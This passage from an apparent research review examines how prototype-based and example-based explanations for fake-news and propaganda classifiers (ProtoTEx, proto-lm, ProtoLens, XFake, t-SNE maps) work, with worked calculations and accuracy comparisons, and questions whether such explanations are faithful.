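Nkalashe cites Bien and Tibshirani and Kim and colleagues for this test, but they used a nearest-prototype classifier, which gives each new item the label of the closest prototype. This requires no further training, so the score depends on the prototypes and the distance measure. An LSTM's score also depends on how well the network can learn from so few articles. The most important comparison missing from the dissertation is with a random sample of the same size. Without it, even the 71% on ISOT is hard to interpret,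 because 167 articles picked at random might have done as well.

The influential articles have a further problem. They came from the convolutional network, so they can't explain the LSTM that supplied the quality scores.

### Why whole articles make poor explanations

Nkalashe took the influential and MMD-critic sets forward and found that, printed unaltered, they were just a list of sentences with no visible key characteristics. This is less of a problem with images. Bien and Tibshirani fitted 88 prototypes of handwritten digits into a single figure, where a reader can quickly see that some people add a serif to a seven.

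The ISOT prototypes average 463 words for true articles and 328 for fake ones. At those lengths, the 167 MMD-critic prototypes total about 62,000 words, which would take more than four hours to read. Even three fake articles total about 1,000 words. Length is less of a problem with the COVID posts, at 35 words for true items and 14 for fake ones.

Even if the articles were shorter, readers would still have to guess which similarity mattered. The display doesn't mark what two articles share, and readers can't compare them position by position, as they could compare the strokes of two handwritten sevens.

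One response is to show statistics instead of the articles. Nkalashe reports that the fake prototypes have more words in capitals and are about 18% shorter than the true ones, although the averages above put the difference at 29% for ISOT and 60% for COVID. In plots of the whole collections, however, fake and true articles had similar lengths. Either the plots obscured a real difference or the selection method exaggerated one, so a reader who concludes from the prototypes that fake news is short may be seeing an effect of the selection method. Other patterns did not hold across countries. Software that scores opinionated language rated the fake prototypes as more subjective than the true ones in the ISOT and COVID sets but less subjective in the South African sets.

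### Word clouds and key phrases

A word cloud shows the most frequent words in a class, with more frequent words in larger type. It takes seconds to read and gives a fair idea of the topics. For example, "farm attack" stood out in the South African fake prototypes. But "president", "country" and "Trump" were prominent in both classes of the full ISOT corpus, and Nkalashe found the clouds from the ISOT prototypes just as hard to tell apart. *Automated Evidence Collection for Fake News Detection* (2021) reports the same difficulty with another collection of 10,700 COVID posts, where words such as "people", "cases" and "test" appear in both the real and the fake cloud.

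Because each cloud counts words within one class, a word that occurs 500 times in each class is large in both clouds, while a word that occurs 30 times in fake articles and never in true ones may be too small to notice. Word clouds also remove the sentence around each word, so "cure" looks the same whether an article promotes a fake remedy or debunks it.

Key phrases keep a little more context. Nkalashe used KeyBERT, which ranks the phrases in a document by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the document's. The display showed the ten highest-ranked phrases per class. For the South African MMD-critic set, one class's phrases were all about the price of the cancer drug Herceptin, and the other's were all about coral reefs in Florida. Each list therefore probably came from a single article, although the set contained 42 true articles and 87 fake ones. A phrase ranks highly if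 it sums up its own article, whether or not other articles in the class contain anything similar. Taking one phrase from each article would give a better picture of the class.

KeyBERT also extracted the phrases from the cleaned text, which produced fragments such as "trip obamas africa". Nkalashe concludes from this display that phrases from fake news are more aggressive. The examples cited are "farm attack" and "people dead", but KeyBERT extracted neither. Several phrases from the influential South African articles are about murder, so the conclusion may be right for that set.

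### Word-contrast plots and SP-LIME

A word-contrast plot addresses the main fault of word clouds by comparing the classes directly. One axis shows how often a word occurs in fake articles, and the other shows the same for true ones. A word about equally common in both, such as "president", would appear near the diagonal, while words found mostly in one class lie away from it. Nkalashe drew these plots with the program Scattertext. In the COVID set, "http", "story" and "trending" were typical of true items, while "viral", "image" and "kill" were typical of fake ones.

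Nkalashe describes the first group as neutral words and the second as controversial ones, but the sources of the items offer a more mundane explanation for some of them. According to Saenz and colleagues, the true items came from publishers' verified Twitter accounts and the fake ones from Poynter, a journalism institute that collects fact-checks. Publishers' tweets usually contain a link, which would account for "http", and fact-checkers often describe a false claim as a viral image. The plot accurately shows which words differ, but readers need to know how the collection was assembled to explain why.

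Unlike these displays, SP-LIME involves a classifier. It builds on LIME, which deletes random words from an article, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the changes. The weighted sum is a surrogate, a simpler model that copies the classifier's behaviour, here only for small variations on one article. SP-LIME repeats this for a representative selection of articles to give an overall picture of the classifier's behaviour. Nkalashe used the prototypes as that selection and the LSTM as the classifier.

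The words that counted towards "fake" were emotional or related to controversial topics, much like those in the contrast plots. SP-LIME is a useful addition because it tests whether a word affects the classifier, and a word can be typical of fake articles without having any effect. But combining the results hides differences between articles. If "insiders" pushes the senator story towards "fake" and a report on a company merger towards "true", a single summary can't show both. Nkalashe also warns that LIME's weights can give a false sense of a word's importance. The output is again a list of words, so readers no longer see the prototypes themselves.

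### Maps of embeddings

Some researchers draw the embeddings themselves as dots on a flat map, with one colour for fake items and another for true ones. A fact-checker could mark the senator story and its prototypes on such a map and see which ones are close. But a flat map can't preserve the distances. On a sheet of paper, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, whereas embeddings of 1,024 numbers allow 1,025 such points. As a result, distant points may collapse together and separate clusters may overlap, which *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) calls the crowding problem.

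The most popular mapping method, t-SNE, gives up on distances and tries to preserve neighbourhoods. It first calculates how likely article j is to count as a neighbour of article i,

p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where d is the distance between two embeddings, the sum runs over every article except i, and σᵢ is a width that the program adjusts for each article so that they all have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The program then places the dots on the map and calculates a second set of probabilities, in proportion to 1/(1 + distance²). It keeps moving the dots to bring the two sets of probabilities closer together.

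*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a t-SNE map can't show how well separated the original clusters were. t-SNE computes the similarity between two articles as a fraction, and adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels out. Suppose that articles in the same class are a distance of 1 apart and articles in different classes are 2 apart. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes 1 and 2 into about 10.05 and 10.20. t-SNE draws the same map from the new distances, even though the classes are now barely distinguishable.

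Their exact construction can require almost as many dimensions as there are articles, which is more than real embeddings have. However, distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, and Bergam and colleagues note that t-SNE is very unstable when they are. In one demonstration, adding a single point in the middle of the data destroyed a map with two clear clusters. Earlier proofs show that clusters which are far enough apart will appear as clusters on the map, but a tidy map does not imply that the data are well separated.

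t-SNE also represents outliers poorly. Bergam and colleagues prove that it can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments it often placed distant outliers inside a cluster. A fake article that resembles nothing else in the corpus might therefore appear among the typical ones, which would hide the kind of case that criticisms are meant to show.

Papers on fake news detection nevertheless use these maps as evidence. *DIVER* (2026) presents a detector for posts with text and images, and cites fewer fake outliers and less overlap on its t-SNE maps as confirmation that its detector outperforms others. *Synergizing LLMs with Global Label Propagation for Multimodal Fake News Detection* (2025) treats clearer gaps between the colours as a sign of a better model. Measuring separation in the original embeddings would be a sounder test, and the accuracy figures already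 show which detector makes fewer mistakes.

The maps may be more informative about topics. In *KEN* (2025), posts from Twitter form several clusters, which the paper attributes to a test set centred on a few major events. *DIVER* offers a similar explanation for subclusters among posts from the Chinese network Weibo. If embeddings group articles by event, the prototypes closest to the senator story may be close because they concern the same scandal, even if they share nothing else with it. A display could help by showing each prototype's distance from the story in the original embedding, with the distance to a typical article for comparison.

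### Prototypes as the axes of a plot

*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) labels texts as positive or negative and plots them by their similarity to two prototypes. The horizontal axis shows a text's similarity to one positive prototype, and the vertical axis its similarity to one negative prototype, both on a scale from 0 to 1. On a t-SNE map, by contrast, a dot's position has no meaning of its own because neither axis measures anything.

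They plotted four texts. Two were much more similar to the prototype of the correct class, and the model labelled them correctly. The third was negative but close to the positive prototype, and the model labelled it positive. The fourth was similar to both prototypes but slightly closer to the negative one, and the model wrongly labelled it negative. For news, the axes would be a "true" prototype and a "fake" one. A fact-checker could then see whether the senator story was clearly on one side or a borderline case, which a list of three fake articles would not show.

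The verdict depends on all the prototypes, though, and the plot leaves out most of them. Xie and colleagues tried between 100 and 1,400 prototypes and found that accuracy generally rose until there were about 1,000. Suppose a classifier has only four equally weighted prototypes, and the senator story has similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the fake ones and 0.6 and 0.7 to the true ones. A plot of the first prototype from each class shows 0.9 against 0.6, which looks like "fake", but the totals are 1.0 against 1.3, so the verdict is "true".

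Each axis also needs a readable label. As in other prototype networks, the label is the training text nearest to the learned prototype, though the two may not match closely. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting a learned prototype of text is an open problem. If the prototypes were texts selected from the corpus, the labels would be exact, but the plot would no longer show how the classifier reached its verdict unless the classifier used similarity to those texts to reach it.

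### Examples retrieved for a stated reason

An early system, XFake, showed users why it had chosen each example. Yang, Pentyala and colleagues (2019, *XFake*) built it from 5,104 political claims rated by the fact-checking website PolitiFact, divided evenly between true and false. Most claims came with details such as the speaker, subject and context.

XFake combined three classifiers. The first used the details and consisted of 80 decision trees trained to imitate a neural network. The second used the words of the claim, and the third used eight simple features of its language, such as the proportion of adjectives and the presence of a question mark. Their accuracies on validation data were 67.1%, 67.3% and 53.2%. Yang and colleagues weighted their scores by 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28, even though the third classifier was barely better than guessing.

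After reaching a verdict, XFake retrieved training claims that matched the details or words its classifiers had treated as important. In the published demonstration, it gave a claim a 76% probability of being fake and displayed two supporting examples. It retrieved one because the context and statement matched, with a score for the amount of overlap, and the other because both claims contained the word "Obama". Users could also see a heatmap of important words, bar charts of the other features and the path through each decision tree.

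Naming the match leaves readers with much less to guess than showing whole articles does. It also exposes weak matches, since few people would accept a shared mention of Obama as a reason to disbelieve a claim. If the display had shown complete articles, their general resemblance might have hidden this weakness. But the examples played no part in the verdict, and the third classifier, which did contribute to it, had no examples of its own. Yang and colleagues tested the system with 147 people and report that explanations helped participants understand and predict its behaviour but took extra time. They give no figures, and the result covers all the displays together, so it doesn't show whether the examples helped.

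*Model-Agnostic and Diverse Explanations for Streaming Rumour Graphs* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2022) explains a rumour on social media by retrieving past rumours that spread in a similar way, and draws each one as a small network of users, posts and links. In its illustration, a user with 10,000 followers links to a year-old article, and someone who has been their friend for one day retweets it within the hour. These numbers appear on the drawing, so readers can compare the cases piece by piece, as they could with the handwritten sevens.

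Their method scores a set of examples for diversity as well as similarity. A user would learn little more from two almost identical past rumours than from one, but two that differ in most respects make it easier to notice what they share. The same idea could work for articles. If the senator story appeared beside a celebrity scandal and a false medical claim, and all three relied on unnamed insiders, the common feature would be easier to spot than among three political scandals. The user still would not know whether the classifier had responded to that feature, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge about their own examples.

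## How does a classifier that decides by prototypes work?

The prototypes in a prototype network help determine the verdict, unlike the examples that XFake retrieves. ProtoTEx, the propaganda classifier from the first section, is the most thoroughly tested network of this kind for news text. Das and colleagues based it on Li and colleagues' 2018 image classifier and replaced the image encoder with a pretrained language model.

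### From a sentence to a verdict

The encoder, BART-large in the main version, turns a sentence into an embedding x. The prototype layer then compares x with m learned prototypes, p₁ to pₘ. Each prototype is a list of numbers as long as the embedding, so the network can calculate a squared distance to each one:

dⱼ = ‖x − pⱼ‖²

This means subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up. A linear layer multiplies the distances by weights to give each label a score,

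score(propaganda) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₘdₘ

and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. An ordinary classifier applies the same kind of formula to all 1,024 numbers in the embedding, whereas ProtoTEx applies it to 20 distances, few enough for a person to read through. The formula also has no constant b. Das and colleagues set it to zero so that all the information passes through the prototypes, although early experiments with their full model gave the same results either way.

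A sentence that closely matches a prototype has a small distance to it. Propaganda prototypes therefore need negative weights in the propaganda score, so that sentences farther from them get a lower score.

To explain a verdict, ProtoTEx ranks the prototypes by how close they are to the new sentence, then shows the training sentence nearest to each of the top few. Das and colleagues published a table of retrieved sentences, including the "witch hunt" sentence from the first section. They highlighted the loaded phrases in the table themselves, and the model doesn't produce highlights.

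### A worked verdict

Suppose a small network has two propaganda prototypes and one prototype for ordinary sentences, which Das and colleagues call the negative prototype. A new sentence has squared distances of 0.5 and 2 from the propaganda prototypes and 3 from the negative one. Leaving out a normalisation step that comes up below, the propaganda score is:

| Prototype | Squared distance | Weight | Term |
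|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda A | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Propaganda B | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Negative | 3 | +1 | +3 |
| Total | | | 0.5 |

The weights for "not propaganda" have the opposite signs, so its score is −0.5. The softmax function gives a propaganda probability of e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or 0.73.

The only positive term comes from being far from the negative prototype. Being close to propaganda A only keeps A's penalty small. Without the negative prototype, the scores would be −2.5 and 2.5, and the propaganda probability would drop below 1%. But a display of similar examples would show only the propaganda sentences near A and B. To cover the rest of the calculation, it would also have to show an ordinary sentence and state that the new sentence counts as propaganda partly because it differs from the ordinary one.

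One can also measure the terms against a reference point, such as a sentence at a distance of 2 from all three prototypes, which would score −2. Compared with that sentence, the new one gains 1.5 points for being closer to A, nothing for B and 1 point for being further from the negative prototype. The close match now accounts for most of the gain, but the display still leaves out the other 40%.

The formula also allows very different prototypes to produce identical verdicts. A squared distance expands to

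‖x − p‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·p + ‖p‖²

where x·p means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. When the linear layer adds the weighted distances together, the separate prototypes merge into one sum. With the weights in the table, the propaganda score is the same as

−‖x − (p₁ + p₂ − p₃)‖² + constant

for every possible sentence, where p₃ is the negative prototype. A network with a single prototype at p₁ + p₂ − p₃ and a suitable constant would therefore give the same verdicts, even if no training sentence were anywhere near that point. This equivalence is guaranteed only without normalisation. Still, it means that the verdict formula alone doesn't make the prototypes resemble real sentences. That has to come from the training.

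### What the training rewards

The training program adjusts the network to lower a total loss with three parts:

loss = L_ce + λ₁L_p1 + λ₂L_p2

The cross-entropy loss, L_ce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. In the worked verdict it would be 0.31 if the sentence really was propaganda and 1.31 if it wasn't. The other two losses tie the prototypes to the training sentences, and the λs set how much they count:

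L_p1 = average over prototypes of the squared distance to the nearest training sentence

L_p2 = average over training sentences of the squared distance to the nearest prototype

L_p1 keeps every prototype close to at least one sentence, which can be shown to represent it. L_p2 gathers the sentences into clusters around the prototypes. Suppose three sentences have the embeddings 0, 1 and 5, and the prototypes are at 0.5 and 4. L_p1 is (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625, and L_p2 is (0.25 + 0.25 + 1)/3 = 0.5. If both prototypes were at 0.5, L_p1 would fall to 0.25, but L_p2 would rise to 6.9 because the sentence at 5 would have no prototype nearby.

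Li and co-workers trained their image network with an additional loss for reconstructing the input from its embedding, which let them draw a prototype as a picture. Das and colleagues left this loss out of ProtoTEx because it made training unstable, so they have to use the nearest training sentences to show what a prototype represents.

### One prototype for ordinary sentences

Propaganda sentences have recognisable features, such as name-calling or exaggeration. Ordinary sentences can be about anything, but they all lack those features. Das and colleagues compare this to a web search, where irrelevant pages are alike only in lacking what the user was looking for. They gave all the ordinary sentences a single negative prototype and used the other 19 for propaganda.

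They also split each round of training into two stages. The first keeps the encoder fixed and moves the prototypes towards training sentences, which lowers L_p1. The second keeps the prototypes fixed and adjusts the encoder and the linear layer to lower L_ce and L_p2, which moves the sentences towards the prototypes. Both stages alternate between propaganda and ordinary sentences. When the program looks for a sentence's nearest prototype, it treats prototypes of the other class as infinitely far away, so an ordinary sentence can't join a propaganda cluster.

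### Normalising the distances

The losses can still be low when the prototypes are useless. If the encoder gives all propaganda sentences nearly the same embedding and all 19 propaganda prototypes are close to it, L_p1 and L_p2 are both near zero. L_ce may also be low if the ordinary sentences are embedded elsewhere. But every prototype would then retrieve the same few examples.

Das and colleagues saw something like this in practice. When they listed the five nearest training sentences for each of the 20 prototypes, the 100 entries contained only 17 different sentences. They then added instance normalisation, a technique from image processing that subtracts the average from a set of numbers and divides the results by their spread. The number of different sentences rose to 88, and almost none of them was listed for more than one prototype.

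Normalisation can also change which prototype contributes most to a verdict. Normalising across the three distances in the worked verdict changes them to −1.30, 0.16 and 1.14. With the same weights, propaganda A, the close match, now contributes the most at +1.30, and the negative prototype contributes +1.14. A display without the negative prototype would still omit almost half of the positive total.

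### Accuracy on propaganda and on other tasks

Das and colleagues trained and tested ProtoTEx on 21,230 sentences from news articles. Annotators had labeled 35.2% of the sentences as containing propaganda. The researchers used 70% of the sentences for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so the smaller propaganda class counts as much as the larger one.

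| Classifier | F1 on propaganda | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| SimpleProtoTEx | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Nearest neighbours, using BART-large | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| ProtoTEx without normalisation | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BERT-large | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| BART-large | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.64 | 0.75 |

ProtoTEx matched BART-large, the model that supplied its encoder, so deciding by prototypes reduced performance little, if at all, on this task. Normalisation mattered for accuracy as well as variety. The evidence for the negative prototype is less clear, because SimpleProtoTEx lacks both it and the alternating training, and either could explain its low score. Even the best classifiers here had F1 scores of only about 0.65 on propaganda, so a user would see many sensible-looking examples alongside wrong verdicts.

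ProtoTEx did worse on other tasks. Wen, Tan and Weber (2024), in *GAProtoNet*, compared it with RoBERTa-large, another pretrained language model, and with a prototype network of their own. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Task | RoBERTa-large | ProtoTEx | GAProtoNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 98.97 | 95.90 | 99.09 |
| IMDb film reviews | 96.38 | 92.39 | 96.53 |
| Yelp reviews | 98.18 | 93.07 | 98.27 |
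| Emotions in tweets | 81.63 | 75.28 | 81.84 |
| Yahoo topics | 75.46 | 70.32 | 73.79 |

ProtoTEx was three to six points behind RoBERTa-large on every task. Part of the gap may come from the encoder, since Das and colleagues built ProtoTEx on BART. The tasks also suit ProtoTEx poorly, because a negative film review is full of negative language, so neither class is just background that a single prototype could represent. The claim that prototypes don't reduce accuracy therefore holds for ProtoTEx on propaganda, but not in general.

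GAProtoNet replaces distances with attention. It transforms the text's embedding and the prototypes with learned tables of numbers, multiplies the results to get attention scores, and discards prototypes that score below a threshold. It then blends the remaining prototypes in proportion to their scores and passes the blend to an output layer. Four sets of transformations, called heads, do this in parallel.

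GAProtoNet is more accurate, but its examples are less closely tied to its verdicts. It finds a training text to represent each prototype by comparing their original embeddings, whereas its attention scores compare transformed versions. The training text shown for a prototype may therefore not be similar to it by the measure the attention scores use. The output layer also receives a blend of the prototypes, so a reader can't look up a single weight for each prototype and label, as they can in ProtoTEx.

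### Similarity instead of distance

In proto-lm, Xie and colleagues kept separate weights for each prototype but multiplied them by similarities instead of distances. The network inverts each distance to get a similarity, which is large for close matches and small for distant ones. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between it and any other class.

This largely removes the problem in the worked verdict. Dividing 1 by distances of 0.5, 2 and 3 gives similarities of 2, 0.5 and 0.33. With the starting weights, the propaganda score is 2 + 0.5 − 0.17 = 2.33, and most of it comes from the closest prototype. The distant negative prototype subtracts only 0.17, so a display of similar examples leaves out much less.

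Proto-lm also gives every class the same number of prototypes. A fake news version would have as many examples for a "true" verdict as for a "fake" one, whereas ProtoTEx has only one prototype for its negative class. However, like the two-prototype plot in the previous section, a display of five examples leaves out most of the prototypes that determine the verdict.

The training losses also differ. For each text, a cohesion loss pulls the K furthest prototypes of the correct class closer, and a separation loss pushes the K nearest prototypes of other classes away. The prototypes had the most varied nearest training texts when K was 1. Larger values of K drew many prototypes towards the same texts, so more prototypes shared a nearest text, but accuracy rose slightly. A developer may therefore have to give up a little accuracy to get varied explanations.

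The balance between the losses also affected accuracy. On IMDb reviews, the network did best when cross-entropy made up 30% of the total loss. Giving cross-entropy more weight led to less relevant prototypes and more mistakes. Without cross-entropy, the prototypes did not help classify reviews.

With RoBERTa-large as the encoder, proto-lm scored 95.8% on IMDb, against 95.6% for RoBERTa-large alone. With BART-large on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, it scored 94.2%, against 94.9% for BART-large alone. Xie and colleagues took most of the comparison figures from earlier publications and tuned their own network separately for each task. These differences are too small to show which model is better, but they suggest that a classifier can use prototypes without losing much accuracy.

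Proto-lm also gives each word an attention weight before it compares a text with the prototypes, and the display shades the words by weight. The shading could narrow down which part of the senator story resembled a prototype, although attention weights are disputed as explanations (see the first section).

### Matching phrases instead of whole texts

ProtoTEx classifies single sentences, but a news article has dozens. *ProtoryNet* (2020) argues that whole documents make poor prototypes for text. It is easy to see why "The food is very delicious!" is similar to "Great food!", but much harder to see why two long documents are similar. *ProtoryNet* therefore matches each sentence to a prototype and treats the document as a sequence of these matches.

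*ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) goes further and matches phrases to prototypes. For example, a single prototype cannot represent a review well if the review praises a film's visuals but calls its plot predictable. ProtoLens cuts a text into pieces a few words long and measures how similar each piece is to a prototype. A small neural network fits bell curves to these similarities along the length of the text and selects the most heavily weighted curve, whose centre and width determine which phrase to extract. The encoder embeds this phrase, and the model compares it with the prototype. It repeats this for every prototype and feeds the resulting phrase similarities into logistic regression, which gives each prototype one weight.

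In one positive film review, ProtoLens matched a phrase about "some great actors" to a prototype about acting. The similarity was 0.730 and the prototype's weight was 0.931, so the match contributed their product, 0.68. A prototype about entertainment had a lower similarity, 0.708, but a higher weight, 0.985, and contributed 0.70. One about humour contributed only 0.14. A display that showed only similarities would therefore rank acting above entertainment, even though entertainment contributed slightly more. This version of ProtoLens had ten prototypes, and the published example shows three of them.

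Matching phrases rather than whole articles makes it much clearer which resemblance counted toward the decision. In the senator story, "insiders confirm" might match a prototype made up of other anonymous claims, so the reader would not have to search two articles for the connection. But phrases can lose their context. In a negative review, ProtoLens extracted "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" as a sign of frustration, though someone who loved the film could just as well have written the same words.

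ProtoLens uses a different method to keep its prototypes close to real sentences. Wei and Zhu sort the training sentences into clusters and keep the 50 nearest to the centre of each. During training, the program repeatedly moves each prototype a limited distance towards the average of its three most similar sentences from this pool. Those three sentences then represent the prototype on screen. Without this adjustment of the prototypes, accuracy on IMDb fell from 90.3% to 88.6%.

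Wei and Zhu report that ProtoLens beat every model they compared it with on seven datasets, mostly of reviews. The comparison on IMDb was weak, though, because MPNet, the pretrained model that supplied the encoder, scored only 84.6%, less than the 87.7% of a simple classifier based on word counts. DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, reached 92.9% in Wen and colleagues' tests. So ProtoLens's 90.3% doesn't establish that a classifier can decide by matching phrases without losing accuracy.

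### Several labels for one text

*ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a phrase-level network that can give a text more than one label. The network splits sentences at punctuation marks such as commas and semicolons and assigns each piece to its closest prototype, which has a score for every label. It adds up each label's scores across the pieces in a sentence and caps the total at 1. It then combines the sentence scores in the same way to score the document, so one strongly matching clause can give the whole document a label.

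As in ProtoTEx, training alternates between two phases, ten rounds of improving the prototypes and then 100 rounds of improving the classifier. To explain a prototype, the system retrieves the training clauses nearest to it and has Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model from Google, summarise what they have in common. The user doesn't have to guess what the clauses share, but the summary describes only the clauses. The classifier doesn't use the summary to choose a label, and the language model may pick out a theme that had no effect on that choice.

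ProtoSiTex performed about as well as RoBERTa-large, which supplied its encoder. It scored 96.57% on IMDb, compared with 96.34% for RoBERTa-large, and 84.17% on emotions in tweets, compared with 83.18%. On a new set of 3,002 hotel reviews with eight possible labels, their macro-F1 scores were 87.22% and 87.23%. Nareti and colleagues list the same IMDb and tweet scores for ProtoTEx as Wen and colleagues do, so the two papers probably don't provide independent evidence that ProtoTEx is less accurate on those tasks.

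Nareti and colleagues call their network only "semi-interpretable". It uses attention to combine each prototype with the document's clauses, then passes the result through several more layers to calculate the prototype's label scores. The same prototype can therefore support different labels in different documents, even though the examples shown for it stay the same.

The error analysis shows that the network can misclassify a text even when the matches look reasonable. It labelled a tweet saying "i love ur angry comments" as anger, apparently because of one strong word. A news classifier could make the same mistake with an article that quotes a conspiracy theory to debunk it.

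### Resistance to small edits

People who spread false stories can reword them to get past a classifier. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) tested in *Robust Text Classification* whether prototypes help against such changes. They used programs that swap in synonyms or alter characters ("Res©ue" for "rescue") until a classifier's answer changes from right to wrong. The texts were film reviews, encyclopedia entries and news articles sorted by topic.

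Prototype networks were generally harder to fool with altered texts than the same language models without prototypes, probably because a small edit only slightly changes a text's distances to several prototypes. The advantage shrank when the network had very few prototypes or when training forced the texts into tight clusters. A developer who tightens the clusters to get tidier examples may therefore make the classifier easier to fool. Training an ordinary model on altered texts protected it more than adding prototypes did, but this requires a supply of such texts.

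### Prototypes inside language models

The encoder remains opaque in all these designs. In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) put prototypes inside the language model in place of self-attention, the mechanism that lets a model combine information from different words. They report that some prototypes came to represent concepts with obvious names, such as "woman". Building a news classifier on such a model might help explain why two articles have similar embeddings, but they tested the model on general language tasks.

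*Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes a model that splits its score for each possible next word into contributions from prototypes and a residual that the prototypes don't account for. ProtoTEx has no residual because its constant is zero. Reporting the residual would be useful in other designs, since a large one would show users that the examples explain only part of the output.

### Prototype networks and fake news labels

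Nobody appears to have published a prototype network trained on articles labelled true or fake that uses its prototypes to explain its verdicts. The accuracy results above come from propaganda, reviews, tweets and similar material, so we don't know how well these designs would detect fake news.

Some fake news detectors use prototypes for purposes other than explaining their verdicts. Lu and Li (2026), in *From Blind Transfer to Wise Selection*, present PANDA, a detector for posts with text and images. Training a detector on one subject, such as celebrity gossip, can make it worse at another, such as health. PANDA therefore uses prototypes to estimate how much each subject would help with the one at hand, then draws only on the most useful ones. The estimate depends on direction, because politics may help with health more than health helps with politics. PANDA improved the F1 score by 1.5%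 on Weibo-21, a Chinese dataset. Its prototypes represent subjects and don't give users examples that justify a verdict.

The term "prototypical network" can also refer to a method for learning from very few examples. Xie and colleagues explain that these methods usually summarise each class in one prototype taken from the available examples, instead of learning several. A paper on fake news with "prototype" in its title may therefore have nothing to do with explanation.

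Other detectors use examples without learning prototypes. Nguyen and colleagues' rumour system, described in the previous section, retrieves similar cases after the verdict, while *RoE-FND* (2025) retrieves them before it. *RoE-FND* finds the stored news cases most similar to a new article, and a language model turns the lessons recorded from those cases into advice on judging the article. The cases can influence the verdict, but no formula shows by how much.

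Adapting ProtoTEx to fake news would raise two practical problems. First, many articles would be too long. Xie and colleagues cut texts off at 512 tokens (words and word fragments), or roughly 400 English words. The true articles that Nkalashe selected from the ISOT corpus averaged 463 words, so many would lose their endings. Second, the labels apply to whole articles, and a fake article can contain many accurate sentences. Matching phrases would make long articles easier to explain, but unless someone labelled the individual claims, the network could learn to treat an accurate sentence as a sign of fake news because it often appears in fake articles.

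The other problem is deciding which class should have the single negative prototype. By analogy with propaganda, it would be "true", assuming that fake articles have distinctive features that true ones lack. In the ISOT corpus the reverse may hold, because the true articles are the ones that share a style. The choice also determines what users see. If "true" had only one prototype, readers who asked why the network classified an article as true would get the same few examples every time.

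## Do the prototypes reflect what the classifier relies on?

Das and colleagues call ProtoTEx's explanations "faithful by design", and a good argument supports the claim. ProtoTEx computes its scores only from 20 distances, so two sentences with the same 20 distances must get the same verdict, and deleting a prototype removes a known term from the sum. Post-hoc explanations don't determine the verdict in this way. Replacing every example that XFake retrieves with a random claim would not change its verdicts.

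But that argument is about lists of numbers, and readers see articles. Suppose a prototype network labels the senator story "fake" and shows three scandal stories. These explain the verdict only if the encoder placed the senator story near those prototypes because of something a reader would recognise, the stories shown closely match the prototypes they stand for, and the three prototypes account for most of the score. The network's design guarantees none of this. A surrogate such as ProtoSurE, which Wei, Fazli and Zhu present in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, must also reach its verdicts in the same way as the model it copies.

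### A negative result for text

Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, a paper from the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, that current prototype networks for text are not faithful. They criticise ProtoTEx and also proto-lm, a model that three of the four authors had built two years earlier and advertised for its "built-in interpretability". Nobody appears to have published a reply.

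Researchers examined ProtoTEx, proto-lm and ProtoPatient. ProtoPatient predicts diagnoses from clinical notes and has one prototype per diagnosis. All three models show each prototype as the training text with the nearest embedding, but they don't use that text to calculate the prediction.

Even a small mismatch between a prototype and the article shown for it can mislead a reader. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, a prototype is at 2, and the nearest training article, which the reader sees, is at 3. A new article at 3 looks like a perfect match because it has the same embedding as the article shown, but it is a distance of 1 from the prototype. A new article at 2 would look like a weaker match, even though its embedding is identical to the prototype.

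Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the "faithfulness gap", the distance between each prototype and its displayed text, in ProtoTEx and proto-lm. They used film reviews with five levels of sentiment and texts from cancer research. The gap was above zero for every prototype. ProtoPatient had smaller gaps, possibly because its prototypes start training at the average embedding of their class and no extra loss pushes them into clusters.

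A gap above zero is unsurprising, since training pulls prototypes towards texts but doesn't force them to coincide. The size of the gap relative to the distances between texts matters more. If neighbouring articles are typically 5 apart, an article 0.1 from a prototype represents it well, but one 4 away does not. Koulogeorge and colleagues treat any gap as unfaithful. They take this standard from ProtoPNet, Chen and co-workers' 2019 image classifier, in which each prototype exactly equals the embedding of a patch from a training image. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's approach, which treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, the size of the gap would be the main result.

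### Showing the closest prototypes

The other flaw Koulogeorge and colleagues identify is in how the methods choose which prototypes to display. ProtoTEx and proto-lm both rank prototypes by closeness, but their scores also depend on the weights. In proto-lm, a prototype with a similarity of 2 and a weight of 0.2 contributes 0.4 to the score, while one with a similarity of 1 and a weight of 1 contributes 1. The display would put the less important one first. ProtoPatient has no such weights, so it avoids this problem.

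Negative weights complicate the ranking further. They let a network assign one label because the text is unlike examples of another, as in the worked verdict in the previous section.

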